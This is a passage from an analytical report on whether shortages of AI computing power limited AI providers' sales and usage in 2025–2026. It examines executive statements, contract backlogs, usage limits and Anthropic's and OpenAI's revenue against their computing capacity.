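Amazon makes a weaker version of the same argument. Jassy wrote that AWS "could be growing even faster" than the 24 percent it reported for the last quarter of 2025, but he gave no alternative rate. He supported the claim with figures that are easier to check: AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* shows growth rising to 28 percent in the first quarter of 2026. That is consistent with new capacity selling as fast as Amazon installed it,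 but stronger demand for AI would also raise growth.

### Targets missed because capacity came late

Reuters' *CoreWeave flags hit from data center delay, shares fall* (2025) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its 2025 revenue forecast on 10 November from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. Analysts had expected $5.29 billion. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed an outside developer that had fallen behind schedule on a data centre.

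The midpoint of the forecast fell by $150 million, or about 3 percent. The company had already earned about $3.56 billion in the first nine months of the year, so the whole cut fell on the last quarter. Expected revenue for that quarter dropped from about $1.69 billion to $1.54 billion, or 9 percent.

This is better evidence than anything Microsoft or Amazon has offered. CoreWeave had published its target in advance, so it could not adjust the comparison afterwards. A customer had already signed for the missing capacity, so we know the demand existed. According to Bisnow, that customer agreed to restructure its contract, and CoreWeave expected to collect the revenue in early 2026 instead. *CoreWeave’s Warning* (Visser, 2025) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 16 percent in a day after the admission, so Intrator had no obvious reason to invent the problem.

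The delay also affected capital spending. CoreWeave cut its 2025 forecast by about 40 percent, to $12–14 billion, because it could not install equipment in unfinished buildings. *Story Stocks* (2025), a market commentary, reports that management described the cut as only a change in timing. An analyst who treated spending on AI hardware as a sign of confidence in AI would have read the cut as a sign of weaker demand. Revenue and spending would then have risen when the building opened, even though customer demand had not changed.

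Charles Liang, chief executive of Super Micro, which assembles AI servers, said in August 2026 that quarterly revenue came in low because some customers were waiting for power, cooling and networking equipment, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. Revenue still rose 91 percent from a year earlier.

In China, the supply of chips also depends on governments. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 Beijing discouraged its companies from buying some of the models that remained legal. That November, Tencent reported quarterly capital spending of 13 billion yuan, 24 percent less than a year earlier, and said that spending for the year would fall short of its earlier guidance. Its executives attributed the shortfall to the supply of AI chips, not a change of plan. Outsiders could confirm both that Tencent had missed a published target and that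 chips were hard to get. The case is still weaker than CoreWeave's, because the target was for spending, not for sales to customers who had already signed.

Wu made his remark at Alibaba less than two weeks later, in a quarter when the company's cloud revenue grew 34 percent. He added that its three-year investment plan of 380 billion yuan might be too small. His claim is one of the vaguer ones because there is no target to compare it with.

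The measured shortfalls are much smaller than the gaps that the vaguest statements suggest. CoreWeave's missing revenue was $150 million, and the lower bound in Microsoft's counterfactual is similar. But each figure covers only the sales lost through one event, such as a late building or a transferred batch of chips.

### Reasons to doubt the speakers

A shortage is a flattering explanation for slow growth because it implies that customers want more than the company can supply. Executives are most tempted to give this explanation when investors are unhappy. In July 2025, with Amazon's shares falling after it reported results, an analyst pressed Jassy about AWS's position in AI, and he defended the business for eight minutes (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing*). Hood also gave her counterfactual in reply to a sceptical question.

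Claims of unmet demand also help justify spending. Altman made his November 2025 remark in a long post defending about $1.4 trillion of planned computing commitments. Amazon cited strong demand, among other reasons, when it announced about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. It later raised the figure to about $220 billion, but Jassy attributed the increase to memory prices, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. The extra $20 billion therefore bought little or no additional capacity, and it isn't evidence that customers wanted more.

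American securities law penalizes executives who knowingly mislead investors about material facts. Forecasts are much better protected if they come with suitable warnings, such as the one Microsoft gives at the start of its earnings calls. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague optimism. The law therefore least restricts the statements that are hardest to test, such as a claim, without figures, that demand exceeds supply.

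Analysts disagree about whether company filings or earnings calls are more reliable. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* found that only five of its 42 companies (Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Dell and HPE) reported the constraint in a formal filing, and it gives those five more credit because lawyers had checked the wording. AI Street's *Compute Capacity Constraints* (2026) argues that lawyers write filings to avoid admitting failures, and that unscripted answers on calls reveal more. Both views have merit, since Hood's repeated sentence about demand exceeding supply comes from prepared remarks, which are as carefully written as a filing, and her most informative statement came in an answer to a question. But naming a shortage in a filing exposes a company to more legal risk, and Microsoft's latest annual report has a new paragraph on the availability of power.

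Microsoft's claims about supply shortages are also more credible because it does not always blame supply for weak results. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Microsoft attributed weak growth outside AI to problems in how it sold its products. A year later Hood cited "execution challenges" for a shortfall in search advertising.

A company's financial commitments are better evidence of what it believes than its statements. By mid-2026 Microsoft had signed leases worth $329 billion that had not yet begun, up from $93 billion a year earlier. Committing to that much would be reckless if Microsoft had invented a shortage to excuse slow sales, so the leases are good evidence that its managers believe demand will exceed their present capacity. They could still be wrong, and in July an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would cope if the industry had overbuilt. She replied that about two-thirds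 of its spending went on chips and other equipment that it could order later or in smaller numbers. She also cited high prices in the spot market, where companies buy computing power at short notice, as evidence of a real shortage.

### What a backlog measures

Companies also support their claims with backlogs. A backlog (in accounts, "remaining performance obligations") is revenue that customers have agreed to pay under signed contracts for services the company has not yet delivered. Backlogs at the main sellers of AI computing power grew enormously within about nine months:

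| Company | Autumn 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $392 billion | $678 billion |
| Oracle | $455 billion | $638 billion |
| Google Cloud | $155 billion | $514 billion |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $496 billion |
| CoreWeave | $56 billion | $104 billion |

The later column comes from *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. Microsoft's earlier figures come from CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, Oracle's and CoreWeave's from Visser, Google's from Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*, and Amazon's from a separate Constellation Research report.

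Together the five backlogs nearly doubled, from about $1.26 trillion to $2.43 trillion. Annual demand for computing power did not grow by that much, because a backlog also rises when customers sign longer contracts. A customer who replaces a one-year contract for $10 billion with a five-year contract for $50 billion multiplies the backlog by five without requesting any more computing power this year. Microsoft's total also includes ordinary office software.

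The part of the backlog due within a year is more informative. In July 2026 Microsoft expected to turn about 30 percent of its backlog into revenue over the next 12 months. That part, roughly $200 billion, had grown 37 percent in a year, while the whole backlog had grown 84 percent. At Oracle only 12 percent of the backlog was due within a year. Even these figures may reflect capacity more than demand, since a provider cannot schedule deliveries from data centres it doesn't have.

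A few AI developers account for much of the total backlog. OpenAI made up about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog in January 2026. Microsoft's whole backlog grew 110 percent over the year, but the part from other customers grew only 28 percent, which implies that OpenAI supplied about three-quarters of the increase. OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, so if its revenue disappoints, all four backlogs could prove inflated at once. Some sellers also help finance the orders they receive, because they own part of their customers. Microsoft, for example, has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

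When an analyst raised the concentration in January, Hood answered that the remaining 55 percent, about $350 billion, came from a wide range of customers, industries and countries, and was larger than most rivals' entire backlog. In July she added that customers other than the leading AI developers had accounted for all of that quarter's backlog growth. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in October Nadella dismissed rivals who show a few quarters of growth thanks to "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity". Microsoft's newer contracts do seem to come from a broader range of customers, but its own backlog had depended heavily on one such customer nine months earlier.

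Shortages can also inflate orders. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) examines why orders vary more than sales. When a supplier runs short and divides its stock in proportion to orders, each customer gains by ordering more than it needs. Suppose a supplier has 80 units and two customers need 60 each. If both order 60, each gets 40. If one orders 120, it gets 53 and the other gets 27. If both order 120, each gets 40 again, but orders total 240 when the customers need only 120. Customers may also place the same order with several suppliers, buy from whichever delivers first and cancel the rest.

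Phantom orders depend on cheap cancellation. Hood says Microsoft has sold the AI chips in its largest contracts for their whole useful life, so a customer that booked the same capacity twice would have to pay for it twice. This makes phantom orders less likely in signed backlogs than in the cases Lee and colleagues studied. Signed contracts can still be changed, as CoreWeave's restructured deal shows, and a developer that runs out of money cannot honour them. Unsigned requests are the most suspect. Two AWS customers each asked for all of Graviton's 2026 capacity. Asking cost them nothing, and they cannot both have been describing a normal year's needs.

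Double counting can occur even when every customer orders honestly. A developer might sign with Microsoft, which then rents part of the capacity from a smaller company such as IREN. Microsoft has a $9.7 billion contract with IREN. The same chips then appear in both companies' backlogs, so adding up backlogs across the industry overstates what final users have asked for.

Backlogs also leave out real demand from customers who pay as they go and from orders that providers decline. Arkady Volozh, head of the chip-rental company Nebius, said in August 2026 that he could have sold all of his 2027 capacity on current terms but had deliberately held it back. Microsoft's backlog fell by $1 billion between June and September 2026, to $677 billion, while Azure's growth rose from 43 to 48 percent. Microsoft's new bookings for the quarter were 12 percent lower than a year earlier, when it had signed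 an unusually large Azure contract.

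## Rate limits, waitlists and reduced service

A provider's choice of which products, customers and hours to limit is more informative about a shortage than a general remark on an earnings call. But limits alone don't prove a shortage, because a company with idle chips may still want to hold back its heaviest users.

### How each kind of limit changes the figures

Businesses usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests. Providers cap this traffic in requests or tokens per minute. A company limited to a million tokens a minute needs an hour and a half to process 90 million tokens of documents. Without the cap, the job might have taken half an hour, but the day's token count would be the same. The cap lowers the count only when the work cannot wait, for example when someone gives up on a chatbot that doesn't answer.

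Subscribers instead get an allowance, which for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resets every five hours. In a July 2025 email, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic told subscribers it would add a weekly limit on 28 August. A week has more than 33 five-hour periods. A person at a desk might use ten, while an agent that runs day and night can use them all, so the weekly limit mainly affects people who leave agents running.

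Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 5 percent of users, but it could reduce total use by much more than 5 percent. Suppose that 95 of 100 subscribers each use one unit a week and the other five each use 50. A weekly cap of 20 units per subscriber affects only those five, yet it cuts total use by 43 percent, from 345 units to 195. The number of subscribers and the month's subscription revenue stay the same.

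Allowances also influence which model people use. Anthropic told most subscribers on one of its more expensive plans to expect 140 to 280 hours a week of its Sonnet 4 model, but only 15 to 35 hours of the more demanding Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so reaching the higher Sonnet figure would require running sessions in parallel. Customers who switch to Sonnet to make their allowance last may generate more tokens than before, but from a weaker model.

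Peak-hour metering makes the same work use up more of a user's allowance at busy times. From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic doubled usage limits outside 8 am to 2 pm Eastern time on weekdays and did not count the extra use toward weekly limits (Anthropic, 2026). During that offer, the company made five-hour allowances run out faster at peak hours (The AI Economy, *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t*, 2026). Some heavy users reported reaching their limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American.

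Anthropic estimated that about 7 percent of users would hit limits they had not hit before. Digital Today, drawing on Business Insider, describes founders and developers who split their work into smaller parts and planned their days around reset times. Work that moves from morning to evening still appears in the monthly total. Total use can even rise, because chips that were idle at night are now in use.

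Waitlists and paused sign-ups keep out new customers, which limits growth in user numbers, but existing customers can still increase their use. In November 2023 OpenAI stopped selling its $20 ChatGPT plan to new customers, and Altman said a surge in use had exceeded the company's capacity. Sales resumed a month later, after OpenAI found more chips.

The length of a waitlist usually overstates unserved demand. Joining is free, people join several lists at once, and few remove their names after buying from a competitor. Companies also use waitlists for marketing. In February 2023 Microsoft announced that more than a million people had joined the list for its AI-powered Bing search engine in 48 hours. It offered earlier access to people who made Microsoft's products the defaults on their computers.

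Suppose a waitlist has a million names. If a fifth are duplicates, half of the remaining people have lost interest, and a quarter of the rest become regular users, the list represents 100,000 customers. The computing power they would need is still hard to estimate from that number, because one programmer with several agents can use more than hundreds of casual users combined.

In a staged release, a provider gives a new model to some customers before others. The model's test scores become public on the first day, but most of its use appears weeks or months later. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to "a limited set of organizations", according to *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026), from the critical blog The AI Downside. By restricting access, OpenAI created a large gap that week between Astra's measured ability and the observed demand for it.

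Anthropic first released Claude Mythos in April 2026 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It said publicly that it restricted access because criminals could use the model for cyberattacks. The Information also reported on an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described Mythos as very expensive to serve and needing to become "much more efficient before any general release". Both reasons limit use of the model, but more chips would address only the problem of serving it.

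Providers can also exclude outside software. Anthropic stopped OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool, from drawing on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. In May 2026 it allowed such tools again but gave them a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). If a customer runs the tool less and pays per token for the remaining use, Anthropic processes fewer tokens but earns more revenue.

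### Why worse answers leave token counts looking normal

A provider can save computing power without refusing anyone by giving customers answers that take less of it. ChatGPT's default setting routes each question to a slow, capable model or a quick one, depending on which it needs. Heim told Scientific American that Anthropic had started making its smaller Sonnet model the default. In March 2026 Anthropic also lowered the default amount of reasoning Opus 4.6 did before answering. According to the software developer Martin Alderson, Anthropic temporarily removed three older models from Claude Code and turned off suggested prompts.

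Suppose a provider's chips produce a million tokens a minute and each answer takes 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the customer never sees. The provider can give 100 answers a minute. If it cuts the reasoning so that each answer takes 5,000 tokens, it can give 200 answers, and the total is still a million tokens. The change doesn't appear in the token count, and judged by the number of answers, service seems to have improved.

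A switch to a smaller model can even raise the count, and if the weaker answer is wrong, the customer asks again, which raises it further. Separate figures for each model would show the switch but not the reduced reasoning, and an analyst would still have to judge whether the answers got worse.

Outages are easy to notice but have little effect on total monthly use. Alderson recorded that Anthropic's website was available 98.92 percent of the time and its API 99.26 percent over 30 days. That is almost eight hours of trouble on the website and just over five on the API. Even if nobody finished their work later, these outages would remove only about 1 percent of a month's use, or somewhat more if they happened at the busiest hours. The Information attributed the falling reliability to server capacity that lagged behind demand, but faulty software also causes outages.

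Slow service also reduces usage, but less visibly. Alderson found that Alibaba Cloud served its flagship model at a median of six tokens a second on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes almost three minutes. Alibaba's chips may have been fully busy, but a customer who would have asked ten questions in an hour might ask only four.

The bluntest response to a compute shortage is to close a product. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, in spring 2026, partly to free computing power, according to Tech Brew. By then, four million developers a week were using Codex, its coding agent. Sora's usage fell to zero because OpenAI withdrew it, so the usage figures no longer show how many people wanted AI video. OpenAI used the chips for other work, so its total usage may not have fallen.

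### Changes from March 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Provider | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Temporary limits on making images in ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Weekly allowance added to the five-hour one |
| After November 2025 | Google | Less free access to Gemini 3 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Allowances run out faster at peak hours |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI | Daily limits on the Plus plan, and closure of Sora |
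| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic | Five-hour allowances doubled, peak-hour metering ended, API limits raised |
| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic | Weekly Claude Code allowances raised by 50 percent |
| May 2026 | Google | Limits in the Gemini app based on computing power used |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic | Automated use separated from subscription allowances |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Five-hour limit removed from three paid plans |
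| 20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 made permanent on dearer plans only |
| Late August 2026 | OpenAI | Five-hour limit restored on the Plus plan |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra released in stages, and new sales of the $200 plan paused |

Tech Brew reports Google's first change and OpenAI's daily limits. The Miami Herald's *AI is getting worse as Google and Anthropic nerf AI models* reports Google's second change, and Enterprise DNA (2026) reports the June change.

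Demand for images jumped when OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT. Two days later, Altman wrote on X that the company's "GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the model. He said OpenAI would temporarily limit use while it made the generator more efficient, and that free users would soon get three images a day. Because of these limits, the number of images generated that week understated demand for the new generator.

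Google also limited use of Gemini 3 after a similar surge in demand, but those limits applied to free users. Free users bring in no subscription revenue, so a provider can turn many of them away without any change in sales, and the effect appears first in lower user numbers and token counts.

The most detailed case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token got full access immediately. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would need prepaid usage credits. Anthropic promised to extend the free period if it could, and to make Fable a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity.

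An export-control suspension then made Fable unavailable for about three weeks, according to Noqta (2026). An analyst who attributed every gap in Fable's use to a compute shortage would wrongly include those weeks.

When the model returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic planned to end this arrangement on 7 July. A few hours before the deadline, it moved the date to 12 July (Android Authority, 2026), and it later moved it to 19 July. From 20 July, the company permanently included Fable in its Max plans and in premium seats on Team plans, still for up to half of the weekly allowance. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan had to buy credits, though eligible subscribers received an initial $100 in credits.

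Anthropic said that demand had exceeded expectations and that it had widened access as more capacity came online, according to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison instead argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made it untenable to leave the best model out of a subscription costing $100 or $200 a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also pointed to Sol, which performed about as well at a third of the cost.

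The two explanations are compatible. Competition from a rival's model can lead a company to serve subscribers it would otherwise have turned away, but the company still has to find the chips. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up chips. The Decoder also expected regular allowances to shrink by a third on 20 July, when a temporary increase was due to end, but Anthropic extended the increase to 31 August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

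OpenAI loosened its limits that summer, then tightened them. On 12 July it temporarily removed the five-hour limit from its Plus, Business and Pro plans (Willison, 2026). It had just reached six million active users and was making Sol more efficient so that each task used less of the allowance. By late August the limit was back for Plus subscribers using Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). In September users also faced "usage multipliers" that made some models use up the allowance faster than others, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026).

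OpenAI may have had spare capacity in July and filled it within about six weeks, which would explain this sequence. Or it may have dropped the limit to win customers and brought it back once they had joined. Either way, some of the growth in use over those weeks came from removing the limit.

By early December 2026, Anthropic had released two further versions of Fable and applied the same rules to all three. According to *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers on the more expensive plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, which use up the allowance faster than other Claude models. Pro subscribers still pay for Fable by usage from the start, apart from a temporary offer for the launch of Fable 5.2.

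### How many companies run into limits

Futurum, a technology research firm, surveyed companies about usage limits in November 2026. The analyst Nick Patience reports that "rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances" had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62 percent of companies using Claude, 37 percent of those using ChatGPT and 32 percent of those using Gemini.

Patience's summary omits the number of companies that answered. The gap of 25 percentage points between Claude and ChatGPT is probably too large to be due to chance, even in a small survey. With separate random samples of only 50 users of each product, sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 19 points.

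The gap's meaning is less clear because the question combined chip shortages with ordinary subscription limits. A company that buys a small plan and reaches its allowance counts as blocked even if its provider has spare chips. Claude's paid plans also had tighter allowances than ChatGPT's. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are flocking to Claude then realizing they can’t use it* quotes an AI educator who called ChatGPT's usage "practically unlimited" by comparison. Some of the gap therefore reflects how the two providers designed their plans.

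The survey also counted companies, not people or requests. Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of hitting a limit in a given month, independently of the others. In a company where 100 people use the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. In a company with ten users, it is under 10 percent. A figure of 62 percent could therefore reflect very little lost work or a great deal. The survey is good evidence that limits were common in business as late as November 2026, but its percentages are not enough to calculate how much demand went unmet.

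Employers also impose limits. *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (Hale, 2026) reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, decided to let employees spend only $29 a month on Claude after some had spent thousands of dollars. An employee who reaches that limit is blocked just as if Anthropic had run out of chips, even though Anthropic would have sold Accenture more. A survey respondent might well report both kinds of limit in the same way.

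Cost limits AI use at many other companies. A survey by the software company Cloudera, reported in *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026), found that 89 percent of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans during 2026 because of token costs. Work that a company drops because of its cost is not latent demand, so the figures for served demand correctly exclude it.

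### Telling a shortage from other causes

Providers limit customers for at least three reasons besides a shortage: to stop abuse, to avoid losses on flat-rate plans, and to move heavy users to more expensive plans. Anthropic's weekly limits of August 2025 had several causes. The company complained of shared accounts, resold access and agents running around the clock, and said that these were "impacting system capacity for all". It also gave a reason unrelated to scarcity, which was that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Usage worth $20,000 would be 100 times the fee.

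GitHub Copilot had the same difficulty. Orosz (2026) writes that GitHub heavily subsidised its subscribers compared with API prices before it began charging by the token.

The push toward more expensive plans is harder to prove because no company announces it as a motive. OpenAI introduced daily limits for Plus subscribers, to prevent very long sessions, at about the time it launched a new $100 plan. In spring 2026, some Anthropic customers found that Claude Code had disappeared from the $20 plan. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* reports that Anthropic described this as a test on a small share of users. Both changes would save computing power, but they would also give committed users a reason to pay more.

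Certain features of a limit make some of these causes more likely than others:

| Observation | Shortage | Losses on flat-rate plans | Abuse | Selling dearer plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit applies only at busy hours | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| It applies to established customers who pay per token | Expected | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The provider lifts it when new chips start work | Expected | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
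| It affects only a few very heavy accounts | Possible | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Customers can pay to continue at once | Possible | Expected | Unlikely | Expected |

The time of day when a limit applies helps show why a provider imposed it. Resale and account sharing do as much harm at night as during the day, and a provider trying to sell more expensive plans would gain nothing by loosening limits at night. Peak-hour limits make sense when chips are fully used in the morning and partly idle later. Anthropic's metering of March 2026 fits this pattern. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, said the purpose was "to manage growing demand", according to PCWorld's *Claude’s sudden surge in users is slowing it down for everyone* (2026). The company could in theory have rented enough extra chips for the busiest hours and left them idle the rest of the day. It chose not to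 partly for financial reasons, but customers still went unserved as a result.

Limits on customers who pay per token are stronger evidence of a shortage. Each extra request from these customers normally brings in more revenue than it costs to serve, so a provider with spare chips has little reason to refuse it. Google's limits on Meta's use of Gemini are therefore hard to explain without a shortage. New API accounts are an exception, because providers often start them on low limits to guard against fraud and unpaid bills.

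Anthropic's May 2026 changes have the third feature, and partly the second. The company doubled five-hour allowances and ended peak-hour metering on 6 May, and a week later it raised weekly allowances by half. VibecodedThis' *Claude Code Weekly Limits Are Up 50%, Backed by SpaceX Compute* (2026) links these increases to a deal for computing power at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. Dai (2026) notes that Anthropic also substantially raised the API limits for its Opus models. Subscribers who cost Anthropic more than they paid in April would have cost it even more under the new limits, so losses on flat-rate plans cannot explain the timing. The higher API limits suggest that the old ones had also held back some customers willing to pay full price.

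Sometimes a provider tightens limits on subscriptions but not on its API. The newsletter Price Per Token observed this during one round of changes to Claude's limits and concluded that Anthropic regarded subscriptions as the easier service to change. Losses on flat-rate plans would explain this pattern, but a chip shortage would explain it equally well, because a company with too few chips will keep them for the customers who pay most per token.

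The sale of extra use is also ambiguous evidence of unmet demand. Subscribers who reach their Fable limit can buy credits, so Anthropic evidently has chips for them at a higher price. Under a flat rate, extra work costs subscribers nothing until they reach the limit, so they may want much more than they would pay for separately. If they decline to buy credits, Anthropic has refused them more work at the subscription price, but they have also shown that the work was worth less to them than the credits cost. Counting all such work as unmet demand would greatly exaggerate how much customers would have bought.

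In *Starving Genies*, the programmer Kent Beck rejects the shortage explanation. He argues that physical shortages would have hit different companies at different times, whereas three providers cut their limits together. He concludes that the limits were a signal to investors that the companies could become profitable. But the companies buy chips and memory from many of the same suppliers, so a shared shortage could also make them cut limits together. And in 2026 they often changed their limits in opposite directions. Axios reported, for example, that OpenAI promised to double its limits when Anthropic capped peak-hour use.

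SpaceX could spare a large data centre, Colossus 1, in the same spring that another company was rationing paying customers by the hour. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimated that Colossus 1 made up about 45 percent of SpaceX's AI computing capacity at the time, and suggested that giving up so much might mean SpaceX lacked demand or had idle chips. SpaceX's own model, Grok, had few business users.

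The evidence for a shortage is strongest for Anthropic between March and May 2026, when it limited use by time of day and lifted the limits as new chips arrived. The company's terms in December are weaker evidence. Anthropic had promised in June to restore Fable to subscription plans once it had enough capacity, but in December the $20 plan still excluded the model, though its subscribers could buy access by the token. Chips may still have been scarce, but a company with plenty of them could have set the same terms to sell its more expensive plans.

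## AI company revenue set against computing power

If AI developers sell everything their chips can produce, their revenue should rise when they get more chips and stall when deliveries stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that allow a rough comparison of revenue and computing power. Neither has published how much of its computing power stood idle, so the comparison depends on how the two measures moved over time.

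### OpenAI's matching curves

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made the plainest claim that capacity sets sales. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". She gave three years of figures, with computing power measured by the electricity it draws. Dividing one series by the other gives the last column:

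| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar gave no dates within each year, but these are probably year-end figures, since annualised revenue is usually based on the latest month or so. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 at $13.07 billion, citing audited accounts that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. That total is compatible with Friar's 2025 figure, because a company whose revenue more than triples in a year earns far less over the year than its December pace implies.

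The match between revenue and capacity looks closer than it is. A capacity rounded to 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so capacity may have grown between 7-fold and 13-fold over the two years. With only three data points, any quantity that roughly tripled each year would fit OpenAI's revenue equally well.

Steady revenue per gigawatt is also a little strange, because newer chips do more work per watt and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. A constant $10 billion per gigawatt in the revenue identity means that these two changes, and any shift of chips between research and customers, happened to cancel out, which a limit on chips does not require.

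Even an exact match between revenue and computing power would not show that chips limited sales, because revenue also pays for chips. Friar said that revenue "funds the next wave of compute and innovation" and that OpenAI commits capital in stages as it sees signs of real demand. If a company orders chips in proportion to its sales, its revenue and computing power will grow together even if it never turns a customer away.

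Expected revenue affects an AI company's computing capacity even more than revenue already earned. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference because they expected sales to grow. Their forecasts influenced how much capacity OpenAI had, so capacity and later revenue would move together whenever the forecasts were roughly right.

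Compute can also raise revenue without relieving any shortage. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* describes how more compute leads to better models, which lead to more use. Research done on chips in 2024 may have attracted customers in 2025. In that case compute raised revenue by increasing demand, and the extra sales are what an analyst checking AI progress would look for.

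Friar believes more compute would have brought customers and revenue faster. She also wrote that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. If so, compute limited growth only in some periods, and annual figures are too coarse to show which ones.

### Anthropic's quarterly record

Anthropic's record is more detailed because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

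| Period | Revenue in the quarter | Run-rate revenue | New computing capacity | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $9 billion (end of year) | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $30 billion (early April) | | Opus 4.6 in use by March |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $47 billion (late May) | Long-term deals with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom; Colossus 1 | Mythos for selected users (April); Fable 5 (June) |
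| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $65 billion (July) | $5.0 billion of short-term compute | Fable 5 made permanent on dearer plans (July); Opus 5 in use by August; Opus 5.5 (September) |
| October 2026 | | $80 billion (end of month) | | |

The quarterly revenue and the last two run-rates come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the full year's revenue minus that of the first nine months. The earlier run-rates come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

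The biggest deals in the table had little effect on sales in the same quarter. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Amazon agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of new capacity, and Google and Broadcom another five gigawatts of Google's next generation of AI chips. Each is more than twice the computing power OpenAI had in 2025, and neither could be delivered all at once. By contrast, Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic could use it to serve customers within weeks.

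Anthropic doesn't publish its quarterly capacity in gigawatts. The nearest substitute is its compute and infrastructure expense, which covers research as well as serving.

| Quarter | Compute expense | Growth in compute expense | Growth in revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | | | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | 47% | 109% | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | 47% | 76% | $0.68 |
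| Q4 2025 | about $3.0 billion | about 47% | 48% | about $0.68 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | about 13% | 132% | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | 64% | 144% | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | 78% | 47% | $1.72 |

Several of these entries are calculated from published totals and ratios. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The entry for the end of 2025 is the least certain, because Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives revenue per dollar of compute as both 67 cents and 69 cents.

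OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt hardly changed in two years, whereas Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold in five quarters. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled while its spending on compute rose by about an eighth. It may have started the year with idle chips, moved some from research to serving customers, raised the output of each chip or sold more of its expensive models. Whatever the mix of causes, a developer can increase revenue for at least one quarter with few new chips.

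It can't do so for long. By March, Anthropic was making usage allowances run out faster at peak hours. These limits came at the end of the quarter in which demand was furthest ahead of spending on compute, which is when a shortage should appear.

### The rental of Colossus 1

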